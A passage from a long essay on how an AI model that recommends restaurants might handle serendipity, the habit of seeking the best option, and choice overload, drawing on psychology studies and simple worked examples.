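E scores highest by a wide margin, but the formula also puts D above C, because mediocre food can score well if it is unfamiliar. A minimum relevance would prevent that. E's score also drops to zero after one visit, so an assistant that maximized serendipity would never recommend it again, however good the dinner was.

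Designers can avoid this by adding a bonus for unexpectedness to the ordinary score, but the weight they choose then determines where the user eats. If unexpectedness gets a weight of w and relevance gets 1 − w, the assistant books A when w is below 9%, B up to 17%, C up to 24%, and E above that.

The formula also measures unexpectedness only against the data, so it can count E as unexpected even if the user has walked past it every day for years. Smets (2025), in *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity*, distinguishes the designer's purpose, the system's features and the user's actual experience, and argues that no single definition or measure will suit every case. Variety may be essential in a news app meant to broaden people's views, but matter less in a film app meant to draw attention to neglected titles.

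### Whether a planned surprise still counts

The serendipity researcher Pek van Andel objected that serendipity that can be programmed is no longer serendipity. The usual reply, which Smets (2023) reviews in *Designing for serendipity*, is that designers can't produce lucky finds but can make them more likely. For example, the film studio Pixar put every employee's mailbox in the central atrium so that people would run into one another, but nobody planned their conversations. A find only has to be unplanned for the person who makes it. Customers have reported serendipitous finds even in a bookshop that advertises itself as a place for them.

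Whether this reply succeeds depends on what serendipity is for. E's cooking can broaden the user's taste whether or not someone arranged the visit, so planned surprises serve that purpose. They do much less for openness to the uncontrolled, since the child in Pasadena didn't plan the snow. An assistant that books E because E scored 0.60 is selecting the surprise itself, which makes it closer to the snow cannon than to the mailboxes.

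Critics also object that measuring surprise makes it another thing to optimize. Smets describes how Discover Weekly, Spotify's playlist of songs new to the listener, pleases listeners, brings attention to lesser-known artists, and lets Spotify sell advertisers access to people in a good mood. These aims may coincide, but when they don't, Spotify has a reason to put its own first. Reviglio warns of "manipulative serendipity", which seldom leads people to meaningful finds. If a company counts clicks on unfamiliar items, its software will come to favor the ones that attract clicks, and the user's recommendations will again depend on a flawed score.

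This objection seems right about surprises that an assistant selects. They can still be worth having. In the Google trial described earlier, rewarding newly discovered interests improved the company's measure of enjoyment. But an assistant that does this is still maximizing, just with a better measure, so anyone who defends serendipity as an alternative to maximizing has to defend something other than surprises the assistant selects.

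### Leaving some choices alone

Alternatively, the assistant could stop selecting. Krook (2025), in *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms*, gives the example of Craigslist, a classified advertising site where users pick a category and see the full catalogue, with no software deciding which items would suit them. Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, argues more generally that nobody can fully design a complex society, so designers should leave space for what they can't foresee. The argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between orders that people build and orders that emerge by themselves.

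Supplying surprises and leaving choices to the user solve different problems. An assistant that books somewhere unfamiliar may broaden the user's taste, but it makes the decision for them. If it shows an unranked list instead, the user decides, but may pick the same place for the tenth week running. A developer could do some of both by always including a few unfamiliar places on the list, shuffling the order and letting the user pick.

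An experiment with a Dutch news app somewhat supports this combination. In *Surprise me!*, Lin, Trilling and colleagues (2025) showed users nine articles at a time, with the middle one hidden in a "surprise box" that always held a random article. For some users the other eight were also random, and for the rest they resembled articles the user had clicked on before. Among the 118 people who used the app for more than five days, the share of clicks that went to the box was 11 percentage points higher for those with personalized feeds. Almost all of them complained that their feed lacked variety.

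The personalization was deliberately simple, so a better recommender might have bored people less. A more informative result is that the group whose articles were all random rated the articles they opened from the box about 0.6 points less relevant, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the others they opened. The hidden articles were no worse on average, but users could read the other headlines before clicking. One plausible explanation is that people got more out of random articles when they could choose among them. The analysis was exploratory, and hiding an article may itself have made it seem less serious.

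### What assistants replace

Critics doubt that there was much self-direction to preserve. People without assistants eat where their parents ate, at places they saw advertised or where people of their class feel comfortable. Mill likewise complained that people of every rank asked what suited their position, or what others of their station and means usually did, and never what they would prefer. He thought it didn't even occur to them to want anything that wasn't customary.

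An assistant could help people conform less to what is expected of them. It might suggest a restaurant that the user would love but has always assumed was for other sorts of people. However, an assistant that relies on the tastes of similar people comes close to recommending whatever people of the user's social position usually choose, and may produce the same conformity more efficiently.

Some of the regret is also nostalgia, as Krook partly concedes about the early internet. In 2011 the University of Sydney began moving books that had gathered dust out of its main library. More than 500,000 went into storage, nearly half the collection. Students protested by borrowing as many neglected books as they could, although they rarely if ever read them. Librarians had also chosen and arranged the books on those shelves, just as a bookseller chooses what goes on the front table.

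Nobody has ever made choices free of influence, so the useful comparison is between different kinds of influence. Parents, advertisers, friends and booksellers push in different directions, and none of them sees everything a person does. Mill borrowed the idea from Wilhelm von Humboldt that people need both freedom and a "variety of situations" to develop. A single assistant that handles meals, reading and travel could reduce that variety even if its advice were better than any friend's.

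People can ignore an assistant's advice, but doing so doesn't reveal what the assistant left out. As INSEAD Knowledge's *In Support of Serendipity* points out, people can skip what they dislike but can take up only what they are shown. Sydney's students could still order any stored book from the catalogue if they already knew they wanted it. The freedom to ignore an assistant is much more useful when people can open the full list with one tap.

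### Users with little to spare

Serendipity is easier to recommend to people for whom one bad evening matters little. In the earlier exploration example, trying E is worthwhile only if the user has more than 23 dinners left afterwards. Someone who eats out every Friday will have that many dinners in under six months, while a parent who can afford a babysitter only twice a year would need about twelve years.

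Too many surprises can also get in the way of people who know what they want. Smets mentions a bookshop so well arranged for discovery that it was hard to find "anything you already wanted". In other research, people who came across too many unexpected things went back to searching for specific ones.

The obvious remedy is to let users decide how much serendipity they get. INSEAD Knowledge proposes a setting for how often a recommender strays from the familiar, and Mill wanted people to try new ways of living only when they saw fit and at their own risk. But a setting can entrench a difference Mill would have disliked, because people without money and free evenings would turn it down and keep getting what they already liked while others developed new tastes. An assistant can reduce that gap by offering surprises where a bad one does little harm. It could suggest an unfamiliar song, or list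 E below the usual booking with a sentence about the food, while leaving the parent's one night out unchanged.

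## Whether seeking the best makes people less happy

Mill thought people gain from making their own choices, but some ways of choosing may be bad for them. Since 2002, psychologists have collected evidence that people who always seek the best option are less happy than people who settle for good enough. If the habit causes the unhappiness, an assistant that always looks for the best option might make its users less happy too, or it might spare them by doing the searching for them.

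### Measuring the habit

Simon thought everyone satisfices, because nobody can examine every option. The psychologist Barry Schwartz and several colleagues proposed that people differ in how hard they try to maximize. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced a Maximization Scale of 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One statement is "I never settle for second best." Others describe flicking through channels while watching a programme, struggling to pick a video to rent, and expecting to try on many relationships, like clothes, before finding a perfect fit. People with high average ratings count as maximizers and people with low ones as satisficers. A separate scale of five statements measures regret.

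The researchers gave the scales to 1,747 people in seven samples. Four samples were students, and the others were health workers at a seminar, people at a railway station and people waiting for jury service. The researchers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. The last column below converts each correlation into a comparison between two randomly chosen people, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

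| Measure | Correlation with maximizing | Chance that the stronger maximizer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.52 | 67% |
| Depression | 0.34 | 61% |
| Happiness | −0.25 | 42% |

If maximizing were unrelated to happiness, the last figure would be 50%. So the link is real but modest, and many maximizers are happy. The correlation also varied between samples, from −0.10 among 401 students in Vancouver to −0.34 among 72 at Swarthmore College.

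Regret seemed to explain much of the link. When the researchers compared people with similar levels of regret, the association between maximizing and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. They tested this idea with a bargaining game. In each round, each of 84 students offered a computer a share of between $8 and $15, and the computer imitated the replies of earlier players. If it accepted, they split the money that way, and if it refused, neither got anything. In the ordinary version, a student whose offer succeeded never learned whether a smaller one would have worked. In a second version, the computer revealed the smallest offer it would have accepted, so students could also regret having offered more than they needed to.

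Maximizers were less satisfied with their results, mainly in rounds where the computer accepted their offer. Contrary to the prediction, they were no more dissatisfied when they learned they had offered too much. They may have protected themselves by bargaining harder, since they offered less than half the money in 48% of these rounds, compared with 36% in the ordinary version. The game is decent evidence that maximizers enjoy success less, but only weak evidence that regret is the reason.

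### Better-paid jobs and lower satisfaction

The best-known study in this field followed people through a choice that mattered to them. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, surveyed 548 students at 11 colleges and universities in November of their final year, and again in February and May as they applied for jobs and accepted offers. The researchers split the students into two halves by their maximizing scores:

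| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job, from 1 to 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November, from 1 to 9 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May, from 1 to 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximizers earned 20% more than satisficers but liked their jobs less. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for sex, age, university rank, grades and subject. Maximizers were less satisfied even when compared with satisficers on similar pay.

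The salary and satisfaction results come from just over a hundred students who had accepted jobs, and both groups were fairly pleased. The students hadn't started work, so they were rating what they expected of their jobs. The maximizers' higher pay also doesn't prove that they chose better. *Maximizers versus satisficers* suggests that they may have focused on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglected other things that make a job satisfying. If so, they maximized the wrong measure, which is also a known problem with AI assistants.

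Maximizers already felt worse in November, before most of them had any offers, so they may have been gloomier people who would have disliked any job. Iyengar and colleagues argue against this. They found that two attitudes, daydreaming about other jobs and wishing they had pursued more options, accounted for most of the maximizers' lower satisfaction and still predicted it after allowing for how students felt in November. But students reported the wish for more options in the same survey as their satisfaction, so disappointment with the job could have produced the wish.

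Schwartz and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about their own results. Unhappy people may blame their choices for feelings that have another source, and so try harder to choose well next time. Experiments by Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese, described in Cheek and Schwartz's *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (2016), provide better evidence of cause and effect. Ma and Roese put people into a maximizing frame of mind by prompting them to compare things and look for the best. This increased regret and dissatisfaction, and made people more likely to return or exchange products. So maximizing probably does cause some dissatisfaction with particular choices, but it would take much more evidence to conclude that it makes people's lives unhappy.

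### Whether the scale measures maximizing

Several statements on the Maximization Scale, such as those about finding it hard to buy a present or write a letter, have little to do with wanting the best. Someone who agrees with them may just be indecisive, and difficulty with decisions is a common symptom of depression. The scale could therefore be linked with depression partly because it measures one of depression's symptoms.

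Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, made this criticism and wrote a narrower scale. It keeps three of the original statements and adds six, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." They gave both scales to students at one American university and analysed 191 sets of answers:

| Measure | Correlation with original scale | Correlation with narrower scale |
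|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Effort put into past choices, such as a car or college | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the narrower scale, maximizers were as satisfied with life as other people, although they still felt more regret. The scale was also better at identifying people who had put effort into past decisions. Diab and colleagues conclude that the original scale mostly measures avoidance, indecision and emotional instability.

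The first study contained a hint of this. Among the people at the railway station, those who demanded perfection of themselves tended to score higher on maximizing but were no less happy than others.

But the narrower scale doesn't show that maximizing is harmless. Most of its statements are about refusing to settle and few are about comparing options, so it would miss harm that comes from comparing. Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011) confirmed in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures* that the original scale measures three separate things: high standards, searching through alternatives, and difficulty deciding. In data from more than 5,000 people, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues had found that those who searched more were less satisfied with life, while those with high standards were not.

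By 2016 researchers had published 11 scales for measuring maximizing, based on conflicting definitions of it. Cheek and Schwartz proposed that a maximizer is someone who aims to choose the best option and seeks out and compares alternatives to find it. They leave regret and difficulty deciding out of the definition, treating them as possible causes or results of maximizing. They also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. A diner who accepts only restaurants scoring above 95 is still a satisficer if they stop at the first one they find.

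This is a considerable concession from one of the scale's inventors, since it removes the statements that looked most like symptoms of unhappiness. It also means the critics and the original researchers could both be right, because comparing everything to get the best may do a good deal of harm even if wanting the best does little.

### Where the link is strong and where it disappears

Most early studies were of North Americans. In *The tyranny of choice*, Roets, Schwartz and Guan (2012) gave the original scale to adults in three places and combined five measures of wellbeing into one. The figures below are adjusted for age, sex, income and education, and can be read much like correlations.

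| Link | United States (307 people) | Belgium and the Netherlands (263) | China (218) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing and wellbeing | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.11, not significant |
| Maximizing and regret | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Regret and wellbeing | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.18 |

Maximizers reported more regret everywhere, but regret was much less strongly linked to wellbeing in China. Roets and colleagues suggest that where people see happiness as the product of their own choices, a poor choice feels like a personal failure. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how much choice people had or how much people valued it. They also recruited the Americans from an online research panel and the others through students' social networks, so the samples may differ in more than nationality. *Are maximizers unhappier than satisficers?* (Oishi, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2014) compared Americans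 with Japanese residents and again found that American maximizers were more depressed and less happy than American satisficers.

The link between high standards and wellbeing varied even within the West. In Belgium and the Netherlands, people with higher standards had lower wellbeing. In the United States there was no overall link, because high standards went with more regret but also with a separate benefit that roughly offset it.

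The findings also depend on the type of wellbeing measured. Most of these studies measured hedonic wellbeing, meaning how pleasant and satisfying people find their lives. Kokkoris (2016), in *Revisiting the relationship between maximizing and well-being*, looked at eudaimonic wellbeing, which comes from developing one's potential and pursuing goals that express who one is. Maximizers scored higher on this, even after Kokkoris controlled for hedonic wellbeing. *The Positive Side of Maximization* (2021) links maximizing to a sense of meaning in life, and *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19* (2024) links it to wellbeing through people's efforts to cope.

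A person can reasonably accept some stress and regret in return for a life that seems more worthwhile. That trade makes more sense for a career than for a Friday dinner, which is mostly for enjoyment. Schwartz and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2002. They suggested that achievement might make up for ambitious people's lower satisfaction, but that this was much less clear for shopping.

The largest summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022), *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, which combined 683 results from 108 papers covering 47,245 people. Maximizers had lower wellbeing on average. Belli and colleagues expected the gap to be smaller when people could focus on the process of choosing instead of the outcome, and when the choice was simple. The results supported the first expectation throughout, but supported the second for only some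 of their measures of complexity.

Research on particular decisions fits the distinction between aiming for the best and searching for it. *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making* (2024), a study of South Korean adults, reports that in earlier work on choosing a partner, people who searched and compared more were less satisfied with life, while people who aimed to find the best were more satisfied. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a recent study that surveyed young Chinese adults three times about their careers, also treats searching as the part of maximizing most closely tied to regret and dissatisfaction.

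But correlations, even hundreds of them pooled together, don't show whether searching makes people unhappy or unhappy people search more.

### When an assistant does the searching

Nearly all of this research is about people who do their own searching. Cheek and Schwartz say that someone who wants the best product and buys whatever the magazine Consumer Reports rates highest isn't a maximizer, because they haven't compared the alternatives. A user who asks an assistant for the best restaurant and eats there is in much the same position, because the assistant does the comparing.

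If searching causes most of the harm, a maximizing assistant could be good for its user, who would get the better option without spending an evening comparing menus. Cheek and Schwartz also predict that people suffer most when they want the best, search hard for it and can't find it, so an assistant that is good at finding the best should help them. The research on unhappy maximizers would then support delegating the search, rather than making the assistant settle for C.

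Iyengar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on what happens when people get help. They measured how much students relied on careers services, published rankings, their families and comparisons with other students. Those who relied on these more got higher salaries but had more negative feelings in May. The advice may not be the cause, since the measure also includes comparisons with other students, and anxious students may ask for more advice.

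By contrast, in a 1999 experiment by Kmett, Arkes and Jones, which Diab and colleagues cite, school leavers who had to use a decision aid to think carefully about colleges were more satisfied with their eventual choice than a control group. However, they still made the choice themselves. In 2004 work that Iyengar and colleagues cite, Simona Botti and Iyengar found that people sometimes prefer to choose for themselves even when it leaves them less satisfied with the result. So users who resist delegating to an assistant might still be happier with the result if they did, at least for some choices.

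Delegating a choice to an assistant removes the effort of searching, but it may not remove the regret. The job seekers who were least satisfied daydreamed about other jobs and wished they had pursued more of them, and a user can do the same after an assistant has done all the searching. The regret depends largely on what the user sees. If the assistant books restaurant A and shows nothing else, the user has little to compare it with. If it adds that restaurant B scored two points lower but had a better terrace, the user may spend the meal wondering about B. But a developer who hides the alternatives to reduce regret also makes it harder for users to check the assistant's work, including whether a commission influenced its choice.

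An assistant also makes further searching almost effortless. Someone who once gave up after ten restaurants can ask for a hundred, then reword the request and ask again. Cheek and Schwartz report earlier findings that maximizers will give up resources for access to more options. Maximizers might use an assistant to compare more options and end up with the same doubts about a longer list.

Free cancellation could have a similar effect. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, described by Schwartz and colleagues, people strongly preferred being able to change their minds, but those who could were less satisfied with what they got. Making a decision final seems to encourage people to see the good side of what they have. But Rebecca Shiner found in 2015 that maximizers were more satisfied than satisficers after decisions they could reverse, at least in the short term. It isn't clear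 whether an assistant that can rebook at any moment would reassure its users or keep them wondering about their choices.

Seeking the best may also disappoint people by raising their expectations. People will expect more of a restaurant that an assistant describes as the best in the city than of one a friend calls nice. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, three restaurants were each worth 80 points, but the top score averaged 87.5. If an assistant books the top-scoring restaurant and announces its score, that score will be 7.5 points too high on average. If it instead picks one of the three at random, the score it announces will be correct on average. The dinners are equally good, but the user sent to the top-scoring restaurant will probably be disappointed more often. The developer could fix this by correcting the scores or not announcing them, without changing how the assistant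 chooses.

An assistant's effect on blame is harder to predict. Schwartz and colleagues argued that people with few options blame the world for a bad result, while people with many blame themselves. An assistant gives people something else to blame, which may be a relief. But they could also feel foolish for trusting it, or for not describing what they wanted more carefully.

The meta-analysis gives one more reason for caution. Maximizers' wellbeing suffered less when they could focus on the process of choosing, so an assistant that takes over that process and leaves them with only the outcome might also take away something they like. This is an extrapolation, since the studies that Belli and colleagues pooled were not designed to test delegation.

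### A trial that could decide the matter

Researchers could test all this directly by recruiting people who eat out every week, measuring how much each one wants the best and how much each one usually searches, and then assigning them at random to one of four groups for three months:

| | Seek the best | Stop at good enough |
|---|---|---|
| User searches | The user compares restaurants and picks the best | The user picks the first restaurant that meets their standard |
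| Assistant searches | The assistant books the top-scoring restaurant | The assistant books the first restaurant that meets the user's standard |

After every dinner, people would rate how much they enjoyed it and how much they regretted the choice. They would also rate their general happiness at the start and end of the study. If seeking the best lowered satisfaction when people searched for themselves but not when an assistant searched for them, the harm would come from doing the searching. If it lowered satisfaction in both cases, even though the restaurants were as good or better, that would be evidence for an assistant that settles for good enough.

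The trial would need to be fairly large. Maximizers and satisficers differed in job satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers would need about 140 people in each, or 560 across all four groups. They would need more to find out whether habitual maximizers react differently from everyone else.

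An extra step could separate the effect of the restaurant from the effect of how the assistant describes it. On some Fridays, the first acceptable restaurant the assistant found would also be the highest-scoring one in town. The assistant could then truthfully tell half the users that it had booked the highest-scoring restaurant in town, and the other half that it had booked one that met their standard. If the first group enjoyed the same dinners less, the developer could have the assistant keep booking the highest-scoring restaurant but stop telling users that it ranked first.

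## Whether too many options harm choice

Even people who don't insist on the best might struggle with a long list. Choice overload is the hypothesis that having more options can make people choose less often or be less satisfied with what they choose. If it is right, an assistant could help almost anyone by showing them fewer options. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how often choice overload happens.

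### Six jams or twenty-four

The dispute began with an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store and displayed either six or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted about 60% of passers-by and the smaller one about 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

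The comparison is flawed because a big display may attract curious people who never meant to buy anything, which would lower its purchase rate even if nobody felt overloaded. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2024), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, prefer to count everyone who walked past. On that count, 2% bought jam when the table held 24 varieties and 12% when it held six, so a difference in who stopped can't explain the whole gap.

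Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The study took place in a single shop, and only 35 people bought jam. The researchers varied the number of jams on display, but the coupon covered the brand's whole range, so shoppers who had seen six jams could still buy one of the others. The researchers also didn't find out whether the buyers liked their jam.

In a second experiment, which did ask about satisfaction, Iyengar and Lepper had 67 people choose from six or 30 exotic chocolates. People with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 12% of the people who had seen 30 options took the box, compared with 48% of those who had seen six.

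Attempts to repeat these results failed. Benjamin Scheibehenne reran the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as had stopped at the original table, and found no sign of overload. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates, and Scheibehenne found none with jelly beans. The new studies differed from the originals in small ways, such as the country and details of procedure. But if differences that small can remove the effect, a developer can't count on it appearing in an app.

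A registered replication would be more convincing, because reviewers approve its plan before anyone collects data. The jam study doesn't appear to have one as of late 2026. *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024) comes closest. It describes a plan, approved that February, to test whether about 1,000 people prefer to keep a choice open even when the extra option doesn't help them. The results would show whether extra options attract people, which the jam study had already suggested, but not whether the options harm them.

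### Fifty experiments and an average of zero

In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (2010), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. For each result, they divided the difference between people offered small sets and people offered large sets by the standard deviation. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. The jam study's result was 0.77.

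The average effect across all 63 results was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.12. Results in journals showed more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on average, and later experiments showed less than earlier ones. Both patterns suggest that journals at first favoured surprising findings. Sales data also give the idea only patchy support. When shops cut the number of products on their shelves, sales sometimes rose but often fell or stayed the same.

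One experiment in the collection closely resembles the Friday dinner example. It offered people either five or 30 restaurants and found a negligible difference (−0.11) in favour of the longer list.

Still, the results varied much more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about 30% of situations would have an overload effect of at least 0.2, conventionally considered small, and extra options would help by at least that much in about 26%. The bell curve may exaggerate how common such effects are, since most of the excess variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest results.

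An average effect of zero is also a little odd if extra options are harmless. The best of seven options averages 87.5 out of 100 and the best of 34 averages 97, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier menu example, so people with the larger sets should have been happier with their choices. Perhaps the options were too alike for the extra ones to help, or perhaps choosing from a long list cancelled the benefit.

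### When more options help and when they hurt

Some experiments in the 2010 collection tested two sets of conditions side by side. Each number in the table below compares a large set of options with a small one, and a positive number means overload.

| Experiment | Easier conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | −0.36 (people knew what they wanted) | 0.72 (they didn't) |
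| Pencils, 6 or 30 | −0.12 (described by one feature) | 0.81 (described by six) |
| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | −0.28 (described by four features) | 0.54 (described by nine) |
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | 0.08 (no time pressure) | 1.21 (time pressure) |

These experiments were small, and the two time-pressure results come from 21 people each, but overload was greater under the harder conditions every time. Pooling the two columns would make overload look much smaller than it was there, and would hide that some people under the easier conditions did better with more options.

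In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) combined 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that change the size of the effect. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when something like a deadline makes the task difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they mainly want to save effort. After taking these conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect of choice overload.

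This contradicts the earlier meta-analysis less than it seems. An average that accounts for the moderators still depends on how difficult the choice is assumed to be. Neither average can be used to estimate how often overload happens in ordinary life, because the experiments aren't a sample of ordinary choices. Researchers often picked exotic products so that participants wouldn't already have a favourite.

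McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, reanalysed this literature with a more careful method. Results from the same paper, or from the same group of people, tend to be similar, so treating them as independent can misrepresent the strength of the evidence. Their model accounts for this similarity at five levels. They found that overload varies substantially with the four moderators and with which of six outcomes the researchers measured. Chernev and colleagues had concluded that four of the usual measures, including satisfaction and putting off the choice, were interchangeable. If they aren't, evidence that long lists stop people from booking doesn't show that long lists make dinners less enjoyable.

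Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer another explanation for the conflicting results. Satisfaction may rise with the number of options up to some point and then fall. Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so they could find harm, benefit or no effect, depending on where the peak is.

We can see this with the earlier model of search, in which an unexamined restaurant is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Suppose two diners each examine every restaurant on a list and pick the best. Each lookup is as bad as losing 1 point of enjoyment for the first diner and 0.15 points for the second, who knows the local restaurants well.

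| Points lost per lookup | Net score with 6 restaurants | Net score with 24 | Change | Best list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7 | 72.0 | −7.7 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 84.8 | 92.4 | +7.6 | 25 |

An experiment with equal numbers of each kind of diner would find an average effect of almost zero, even though list length matters a good deal to both kinds. Zhang and Xu argue that the conflicting results in the literature form a pattern that would be likely only if satisfaction rises and then falls as the list grows, and if circumstances move the peak. This evidence is indirect, and an experiment that tested many list lengths under the same conditions would be better.

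Overload is strange because the first diner could stop after nine restaurants and ignore the rest, as a satisficer would. Dean and colleagues point out that theories of limited attention do not easily explain why overloaded people fail to do this. One possible reason is that a long list raises people's expectations, or makes them worry about what they have missed, even if they read only the top of it.

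### A more sensitive test

Dean and colleagues think most experiments use too strict a test for overload. They focus on one kind of overload, in which people with more options more often stay with a default, such as buying nothing. Researchers usually check whether people choose the default more often from the large set than from the small one. Without overload, though, people should choose it much less often from the large set, because a longer list is more likely to contain something they prefer.

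Suppose each jam in the jam study has the same independent chance of making a shopper buy. If 12% of shoppers buy from a table of six, that chance is about 2% per jam, and about 38% should buy from a table of 24. If overload cut that to 15%, more than half of the expected buyers would have given up, yet the usual test would show that extra options had increased sales. The 38% is probably too high, because some shoppers dislike all jam and so real tastes aren't independent. The usual test would still fail to detect any overload weaker than the benefit of the extra options.

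They solved this by comparing the large set with many smaller ones. They recruited people online and analysed choices from 1,832 of them. The default was a sure seven points, worth $3.50. The alternatives were sums written out in words, such as "two plus six minus four minus three", and people who chose one earned its total. Of the 12 sums, two were worth more than seven points, one exactly seven, and nine less. Each person made ten choices, one from the full set and nine from random small sets that contained the default and one or two sums.

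In the full set, 22.3% of people kept the default, compared with an average of 70.7% in the small sets. The usual comparison would therefore show no overload. But most of the small sets contained nothing better than the default, so people were right to keep it. A more useful comparison is with the small sets that contained one of the good sums, because those sums were also in the full set. In five small sets, significantly fewer people kept the default than in the full set, even after the researchers corrected for making 78 comparisons.

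Dean and colleagues estimate that if the extra sums did no harm, only about 11% of people should have kept the default in the full set. So roughly one person in nine kept the default but would have chosen a sum from a shorter list. A second test, which assumes that people have stable preferences, suggests that overload began with just three options, including the default.

This is good evidence that long lists can put people off choosing, but it comes from a task in which every option takes effort to evaluate and has one correct value. Choosing what to eat is very different. Another team used the same method with lotteries and found no overload, possibly because the default was obviously worse than the alternatives. In the sums task, a calculator would have removed the problem without removing any options.

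### Shoppers, diners and donors

UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the largest recent experiment, which took place on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. For two months in 2020, shoppers who asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes received an automatic message. It recommended that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm had chosen. More than 1.6 million people viewed a message.

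Two products drew the most clicks and purchases. Adding a third or fourth reduced both, especially for expensive items and during the working week. About two thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who didn't start looking at all. The researchers suspect that people put off choosing because they expected to regret a wrong choice.

The message resembles one an assistant would send to suggest a few options, so this is some of the most relevant evidence available. But Alibaba measured sales, and a shopper who didn't buy a second blender may have been better off. The added products were also similar to the first, so they gave shoppers little that was new. A shortlist with one Italian restaurant and one Thai restaurant would offer more, for the reasons Peng and colleagues gave.

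*Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* studies a food delivery platform, which is even closer to Friday dinner. It reports that when the range of options grew, more new customers joined but the remaining customers ordered less often. This resembles the jam table, where the bigger display attracted more people but sold less jam. The study's model suggests that the platform could earn more from existing customers by showing selected ones fewer options.

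An experiment on charitable giving had the opposite result. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave 2,248 people in Britain £2.50 each and let them donate as much of it as they liked over two rounds. People first picked a cause, such as animal welfare, and then saw either five or 40 local charities. The longer list raised donations by about £0.04, although the researchers had predicted it would reduce them. Letting people split their money among several charities raised donations by £0.23.

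The longer list also made donors more satisfied, although they found the choice harder and felt more regret. Yeganloo and colleagues conclude that people suffered from choice deprivation, or having too few options. They reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and the effect of the longer list was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation among people who could pick only one charity. The participants had all given to charity in the past year and had already chosen a cause, so most probably had some idea of what they wanted. Chernev and colleagues would expect little overload under those conditions.

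Other charity studies that Yeganloo and colleagues review have had mixed results. On an Indonesian platform that showed donors photographs and stories of individuals in need, donations were highest with three recipients, lower with eight and lower still with ten. One experiment tried 16 different list lengths and found no significant effect on whether people gave. Others found that people were least likely to give when the list was of medium length, the reverse of the curve Zhang and Xu propose. So researchers don't yet know which list length works best, even for charitable giving.

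### What overload would justify

Where overload does occur, it gives an assistant a reason to show a short list, but it doesn't determine which options belong on it. Picking three restaurants at random from a directory of a hundred would reduce overload as much as picking the three with the highest estimated scores. But if the restaurants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of three random ones will average about 75, while the best of the three highest-scoring ones will be close to 100 if the assistant's estimates are accurate. The random list would do as well only if the estimates were nearly worthless. Overload is therefore an argument for filtering, which a maximizing assistant already does.

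Choice overload is a weaker argument for cutting a list to one option than for shortening it. On Alibaba, two products did better than one, although these shoppers had already looked at the first product and hesitated. Most of the other experiments compared a handful of options with a few dozen, so they provide little evidence about users who get no choice. An assistant that books an option without asking needs another justification, such as saving the user's time.

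If overload turns out to be rare, that justification remains, but the common claim that people need an assistant to choose for them because modern life offers too many options would be weaker. A user with clear tastes may do better with the full list. The unranked list of five restaurants in the Friday example is also shorter than the average small set in the 2010 meta-analysis.

But a finding that long lists are harmless wouldn't favour chance or unranked lists either. These experiments compared more options with fewer, not a considered choice with a coin toss, or a ranked list with an unranked list of the same options. Someone who thinks users should browse for themselves can cite the null results against the objection that browsing will overwhelm them, but still has to show that browsing benefits them.

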